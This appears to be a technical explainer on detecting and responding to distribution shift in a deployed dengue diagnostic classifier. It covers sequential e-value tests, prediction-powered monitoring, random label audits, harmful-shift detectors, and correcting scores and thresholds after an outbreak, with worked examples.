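For each patient, the e-value is the corrected probability of the actual diagnosis divided by the old one. If the patient with a score of 0.10 has dengue, the wealth is multiplied by 0.355/0.10 = 3.55, and if not, by 0.645/0.90 = 0.72. If the old probability is right, the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 3.55 + 0.90 × 0.72 = 1. The logarithm of the wealth is how much better the corrected probabilities have done in total than the old ones on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of predictive accuracy. A team that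 already tracks this score for both sets of probabilities can get the test statistic by subtracting one total from the other.

The features' evidence cancels out of this e-value, so its growth rate measures only the evidence that the labels add. With the dengue classifier's predictions as the features, that rate is 0.306 − 0.082 = 0.224 nats per diagnosis. The clinic would need about 13 diagnoses to confirm a correct proposal of 68%.

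A rejection shows that the corrected probabilities predict the diagnoses better than the old ones, but it doesn't show that the prevalence is 68%. If the true prevalence were 50%, correcting to 68% would still be slightly better than keeping the old 30%, and the wealth would reach 20 after about 250 diagnoses. Choi therefore recommends estimation methods for anyone who wants to know the size of the shift. A rejection also doesn't prove that anything has changed, because scores that were already too low before deployment could produce the same result.

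Choi's simulations with a regression model illustrate that a rejection gives little information about the size of a shift. The true shift moved the mean outcome by one standard deviation and increased the variance. The proposed corrections missed the true mean by up to one standard deviation in either direction. One of them changed only the variance, yet its log wealth after 50 observations was positive on average. As with the label-free e-value, a wrong proposal reduces power but does not itself cause false alarms.

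Being able to stop at any time reduced power only slightly in these simulations. With 50 observations and a correct proposal, the sequential test had a power of 96.3%, compared with 99.3% for a test calibrated for that sample size. Choi also measured how much a reliable proposal improves predictions. With 10 labelled outcomes, the average prediction loss was 1.79 without correction, 1.65 with a correction estimated from those outcomes, and 1.59 with the true correction.

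### Prediction-powered e-values

Prediction-powered inference uses predictions for every input and corrects them with a random sample of true labels. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the idea to sequential tests. Let e(y) be a bet on the diagnosis y, let ŷ be the prediction, and suppose the clinic obtains each diagnosis with a known probability r. The new bet is

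- e(ŷ), if the clinic doesn't obtain the diagnosis
- e(ŷ) + (e(y) − e(ŷ)) / r, if it does

Dividing by r makes up for the diagnoses the clinic didn't collect, so the expected value is the same as if the clinic had bet on every diagnosis, however bad the predictions are. This is true even if the label shift assumption fails, so the test could also detect the outbreak in which a fall in sensitivity hides the rise in prevalence.

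But dividing by r can make the correction large enough to turn the e-value negative. To prevent this, r must be at least 1 − a/b, where a and b are the smallest and largest payoffs of the original bet. For a bet on 68% prevalence, the payoffs are 0.46 and 2.27, so the clinic would have to test 80% of its patients. To test only 10%, it would have to reduce the stake η from 1.81 to about 0.11.

With this stake and the classifier's predictions, the clinic needs about 100 patients to detect the outbreak, 10 of whom have a diagnosis. It would do just as well if it ignored the predictions and bet at full stake on those 10 diagnoses. A label-free test needs only 37 patients, but it assumes label shift.

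Predictions helped much more in an experiment by Csillag and colleagues, who monitored the error rate of a model that classifies forest cover. They obtained labels for about 0.5% of the inputs and gradually corrupted the labels to simulate a decline in accuracy. The prediction-powered test raised the alarm far sooner than a test that used only those labels. A third test treated predictions as labels and raised the alarm before the error rate had exceeded the permitted level.

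Tenzer and colleagues found that a prediction-powered test gained little from unlabelled data when the features were weakly correlated with the class. Their version of this test reduces the weight of the predictions as they become less informative, so it bets almost entirely on the labels. Their own method can still use the difference between new and null predictions, but it must assume label shift.

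### A random audit of the classes

The clinic can also use labels to test the label shift assumption. In an audit, it chooses a random 10% of its patients for a full laboratory diagnosis, regardless of the classifier's predictions. The results give direct estimates of the current prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, and the clinic can place a separate bet on each.

In the outbreak where a fall in sensitivity hides a rise in prevalence to 40%, a bet on the audited diagnoses would reach a wealth of 20 after about 133 audits, or 1,330 patients at an audit rate of 10%. This is slow, but a label-free test can't detect the rise at all.

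The new fever that lowers specificity to 75% creates the opposite problem by making prevalence appear to rise to 39%. The audit would show that prevalence is still 30%, and about 170 diagnoses would be enough to reject 39%. To find the cause, the clinic can bet that the classifier now flags a larger share of patients without dengue. That bet needs about 197 patients without dengue, or 280 diagnoses in all. Comparing the full distribution of scores within each class could reveal changes that don't affect sensitivity or specificity.

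The selection has to be random because the patients whom doctors would choose to test are not typical. Suppose the clinic tested only flagged patients during the hidden outbreak. It would see the proportion of them with dengue rise from 62.5% to 68%, which looks like a minor change. It would miss the larger rise among the patients the classifier clears, from 14% to 26%.

The chance of selection can differ between people, as long as it is known and never zero. If a clinic tests every hospital patient but only a random 10% of outpatients, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their second blood samples, an analyst can estimate prevalence by counting each sampled outpatient ten times. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues choose which inputs to label and use predictions on all inputs to reduce random error. On regression benchmarks, their estimates of a model's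 average loss remained unbiased and varied less than those from simple random sampling.

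## Does an alarm mean that the classifier has become worse, and what should follow?

An alarm is evidence that the class proportions have changed, but the classifier may not be making more mistakes. Under label shift, its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Whether it does better or worse overall depends on the direction of the change and on which mistakes matter most.

### An outbreak makes positives more reliable and negatives less so

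Accuracy is the share of patients that the classifier gets right. For the dengue classifier, it is

accuracy = 0.70π + 0.82(1 − π) = 0.82 − 0.12π

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Flagged patients who have dengue | 30.2% | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Cleared patients who have dengue | 3.9% | 13.6% | 43.7% |
| Missed cases per 100 patients | 3.0 | 9.0 | 20.4 |
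| False positives per 100 patients | 16.2 | 12.6 | 5.8 |

The outbreak lowers accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, while a fall in prevalence to 10% would raise it. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, neither shift would change accuracy.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a clinic might consider a missed case twice as bad as a false positive. If each missed case counts as two errors, the classifier's total per 100 patients is 2 × 9.0 + 12.6 = 30.6 in ordinary times and 46.6 in the outbreak. Flagging every patient would give a total of 70 in ordinary times but only 32 in the outbreak. By this measure, the classifier does worse in the outbreak than flagging everyone, although its accuracy has fallen by less than five points.

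### Tracking mistakes with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Their monitor compares confidence limits on the old and new error rates. It needs the true labels of at least some new inputs, though these labels may arrive late. The user chooses a bounded measure of loss and the largest increase to tolerate. The limit on false alarms then holds for any kind of shift, even if the data keep changing.

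The monitor was tested on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Motion blur, zigzag lines and displacement of the digit all changed the images, but only displacement consistently and seriously harmed the network's performance, though it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. In photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused a significant loss of performance.

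They also simulated label shift, starting with 25% positives and tolerating a rise of five percentage points in the error rate. The classifier misclassifies about 33% of positives and 6% of negatives, so a shift to 40% positives is benign and a shift to 50% is harmful. By the same standard, the dengue outbreak would be benign.

Even if the clinic tolerates no increase in the error rate, the fall in accuracy is hard to detect. A bet on the new error rate would need about 510 diagnoses to reach a wealth of 20 if the old rate were known exactly, and about 3,400 if the bet used an upper limit calculated from 1,000 old diagnoses. A bet on the share of patients who are missed cases would need only about 50 diagnoses, because that share more than doubles. The label-free test needs 37 patients and no diagnoses, but it detects label shift, not a fall in accuracy.

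For data that drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average expected loss since monitoring began, so a late change takes time to show. After 1,000 ordinary patients and 100 outbreak patients, the average error rate has risen only from 21.6% to 22.0%. Starting a new test at every observation, as an e-detector does, can avoid this delay.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that tracks many decision thresholds at once. After each decision, the monitor receives the true label and computes the loss z that each threshold would have caused. It then multiplies each threshold's wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where ε is the highest acceptable expected loss and λ ≥ 0 is a stake fixed beforehand. The monitor marks a threshold as unreliable when that threshold's wealth reaches 1/δ.

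The clinic could use this method to keep missed cases below 10% of patients. In the outbreak, the clinic would reject the threshold of 0.33 after about 63 diagnoses and could consider the remaining thresholds as replacements. For each threshold that stays within the acceptable loss, the probability of ever rejecting it is at most δ. This guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't extend to one the clinic picks from those remaining.

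### Predicting mistakes without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. They use old labelled data to choose the cut-off in predicted error that best separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, they monitor the share of inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

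The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs with a high predicted error but a low true error do not, on average over time, become more common after deployment. This assumption held in about half of the experiments, and in the others the increase was often below one percentage point. In tests on four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts on average, with a false discovery proportion of 11%. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with a false discovery proportion of 41%.

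Amoukou and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict income in one US state and applied them to other states and later years. Their method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with a false discovery proportion of 1.9%, while averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. Because their method missed about half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that performance had not declined.

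Label shift is difficult for an error predictor because the same features imply a different probability of dengue after the change. Suppose that the error predictor uses only the dengue classifier's yes-or-no output. In ordinary times, the classifier is wrong about 37.5% of flagged patients and 13.6% of cleared ones, so flagged patients have the higher predicted error. The outbreak increases their share from 33.6% to 53.4%, and the monitor would report more mistakes among them. In fact, false positives fall from 12.6% to 5.8% of all patients. (Amoukou and colleagues would reject this crude predictor at the calibration stage, since most flagged patients are not mistakes.)

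*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) looks for disagreement between models instead. Its method, D3M, represents the classifier's uncertainty by learning a distribution over possible final layers. It uses this distribution to draw many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of unlabelled inputs, and records the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the classifier. D3M raises an alarm if this share is higher than in most batches of ordinary data.

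With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 69% of harmful shifts between hospitals in heart disease data, 74% between two sets of photographs and 99% between hospitals in images of lymph nodes. The heart disease result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. On hospital records, D3M rarely raised an alarm when performance stayed about the same over several years, and it detected the decline when a model trained on younger adults was applied to older patients.

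D3M limits the false-alarm rate for each batch, not for the whole monitoring period. At the 10% rate used in the benchmark tests, 20 independent batches of ordinary data would give an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The theory behind D3M also assumes that a fixed rule assigns a label to every input and that only the distribution of inputs changes. Dengue doesn't fit the first assumption, because patients with the same eight measurements can have different diagnoses.

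Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind label-free guarantees are difficult to check. They apply prediction-powered inference to the loss, with a few true labels in each batch and another model's predictions as synthetic labels. Their estimate is

η · (mean synthetic loss, unlabelled) + (mean true loss, labelled) − η · (mean synthetic loss, labelled)

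Here η controls how much the estimate relies on the unlabelled data. Good predictions let the monitor detect harm sooner with the same number of labels, and bad ones don't bias the estimate. The false-alarm guarantee is the same kind as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and needs no assumption about the shift. The clinic would need a second model to track error rates, because using the classifier's own predictions as labels would make every synthetic error zero.

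### Allowing for harmless changes in the inputs

*WATCH* uses labels to test a null hypothesis that allows the inputs to change, provided that P(Y|X) stays fixed and the monitor can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. The monitor gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs, then tests whether the model's errors on new data are unusual by comparison. On medical spending data, an ordinary conformal test raised alarms after a benign change in the inputs, but the weighted test adapted and raised none.

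On three datasets, the paper's method detected harmful changes in P(Y|X) with an average delay of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test at the same false-alarm level of 1%. The advantage was much smaller when both methods worked as repeated detectors with a target run length of 20,000, and on one dataset it disappeared.

A second test in *WATCH* checks only the inputs. *WATCH* attributes the change to P(Y|X) if only the main test raises an alarm, and to an extreme change in the inputs if both do. Label shift changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), so a clinic using this rule could mistake a dengue outbreak for an extreme change in the inputs and retrain its model when correcting the scores would have been enough.

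### When a test for label shift is the better choice

A label-free test for label shift is the better choice if the clinic wants to know about prevalence itself, diagnoses arrive too late to be useful, and the clinic has good reason to expect each class to look as it did before. It also suits a problem that the clinic can fix by correcting the scores.

The test is a poor choice if mistakes are the only concern and the classifier separates the classes almost perfectly. If sensitivity and specificity were both 99%, accuracy would be 99% at any prevalence. The test would detect the outbreak within about ten patients, even though the classifier would need no repair.

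A label-free test also can't replace error tracking when the classes may change. In the earlier example where patients with dengue came to resemble those without it, the predicted-positive share stayed at 33.6% while accuracy fell to 72%, so a label-free test can't detect the decline.

Error tracking, by contrast, may not reveal the cause of a drop in accuracy. The new fever that lowers specificity to 75% reduces accuracy to 73.5%, almost the same as the 73.8% in the outbreak. The clinic should correct the scores for a higher prevalence after the outbreak, but the same correction after the new fever would create more false positives. A clinic with some diagnoses can therefore run both monitors, each with a false-alarm limit of 2.5%, to keep the total at 5%.

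### Finding the cause before changing the model

The first step after an alarm is to inspect the features. A laboratory may have changed its equipment or started reporting white cell counts in different units. Under label shift, a single prevalence must explain the new distributions of all the features. For example, if 60% of new patients had a low white cell count, no prevalence could explain it, because only about half of the old patients with dengue had a count that low.

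The next step is to diagnose a random sample of new patients. If the prevalence is 68%, diagnosing 50 patients estimates it with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 9.6 points from 100 predictions.

If the diagnoses show that sensitivity or specificity has changed, the clinic may have to retrain the classifier or temporarily stop using it. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also suggest a deeper performance audit or a "shadow deployment", in which a candidate model runs alongside the old one without affecting decisions. If the classes look the same as before, the clinic can keep the model and correct its scores.

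### Correcting the scores for a new prevalence

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has dengue are the odds in the whole group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which depends on the patient's features. Label shift changes only the odds in the whole group, so

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

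For the outbreak, the correction factor is (0.68/0.32) / (0.30/0.70), or 4.96. For a patient with a score of 0.30, the correction raises the odds from 0.43 to 2.125, which is a probability of 0.68. This patient's features are no evidence either way, so the score moves from the old prevalence to the new one. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.83. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the same rule in reverse, dividing a classifier's odds by the group's odds to get a likelihood ratio.

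The clinic needs an estimate of the new prevalence to make this correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the prevalence and the corrected scores together:

1. Start by guessing that the prevalence is still π_old.
2. Correct every new patient's score for the current guess.
3. Take the average corrected score as the next guess.
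4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

This is an expectation-maximization algorithm. Step 2 calculates each patient's expected diagnosis, and step 3 chooses the prevalence that best fits those expectations. No round can lower the likelihood of the observed features.

For the ten patients whose scores appeared earlier, the algorithm's guess rises from 30% to 47%, 60%, 68% and 74%, and eventually settles at 89%. Of all fixed bets, a bet on 89% would have earned the most on these patients, turning a wealth of 1 into 8.9, compared with 6.7 for a bet on 68%. But ten patients are far too few for a precise estimate, since the standard error is about 27 percentage points.

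A clinic without calibrated scores can estimate the prevalence from the predicted-positive share instead.

### Data that trigger an alarm exaggerate the change

The clinic shouldn't estimate the new prevalence from the patients who triggered the alarm. An alarm sounds when the data look unusual enough, so the data up to that moment are a biased sample.

Suppose a single account uses the classifier's predictions to bet that prevalence is 68%, and the alarm sounds when its wealth reaches 20. The account makes money only if the classifier flags more than 43.3% of patients. So at every alarm, the share flagged since the account opened is above 43.3% and the estimated prevalence is above 48%, even if the alarm is false and the true prevalence is still 30%.

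In a real outbreak, the estimate also depends on when the alarm sounds:

| Patients before the alarm | Flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 87% |
| 37 | 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 47 | 56% |

Estimates of the outbreak's size are too high after quick alarms, which come from chance runs of positives. They are too low after slow alarms, but by less, so the average estimate is around ten percentage points too high. A CUSUM detector adds another bias if the clinic uses the largest account to decide when the outbreak began, because that account belongs to the starting date that makes the later data look most unusual.

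To avoid these biases, the clinic can estimate the prevalence from patients who arrive after the alarm, using a sample size fixed in advance. If it can't wait, it can treat the first estimate as provisional and replace it later. If the outbreak is still growing, even a good estimate soon goes out of date.

### Choosing a new threshold and restarting the monitor

Correcting the scores changes what a decision threshold means. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false positive, the clinic should flag every patient whose probability of dengue is above one third, which is close to its threshold of 0.33. During the outbreak, however, a threshold of 0.33 on the old scores would flag only patients whose true probability is above 71%. The clinic should apply the threshold to the corrected scores, which is the same as flagging patients with old scores above 0.09.

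The best threshold depends on the clinic's aim. To maximize accuracy, the clinic would flag corrected scores above 0.50, or equivalently old scores above 0.17. If it wants the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, it can keep the threshold of 0.33 on the old scores, because that sum doesn't depend on prevalence.

The monitor then needs a new null hypothesis. A monitor that uses scores should take the corrected scores and the new prevalence as its baseline. A monitor that uses predictions needs the predicted-positive share at the new prevalence. If the threshold has changed, the clinic must first recalculate sensitivity and specificity from old labelled records. A retrained classifier needs null data that its developers did not use for training.

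Since the new baseline comes from only a few patients, the restarted monitor should allow for error in that baseline. Suppose the clinic keeps its old predictions and wants to know when prevalence has returned to 30%. It would need about 38 patients if it knew the outbreak's predicted-positive share exactly. It would need about 180 if it bet against a lower limit on that share calculated from 100 outbreak patients, and about 65 with the tighter limit from 1,000. The clinic can start with the looser limit and begin a new test once it has more data.

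Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total probability of a false alarm below 5%, the clinic can allow 2.5% for the first run, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later run. *WATCH* instead resets a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic after each alarm, which controls the average run length.
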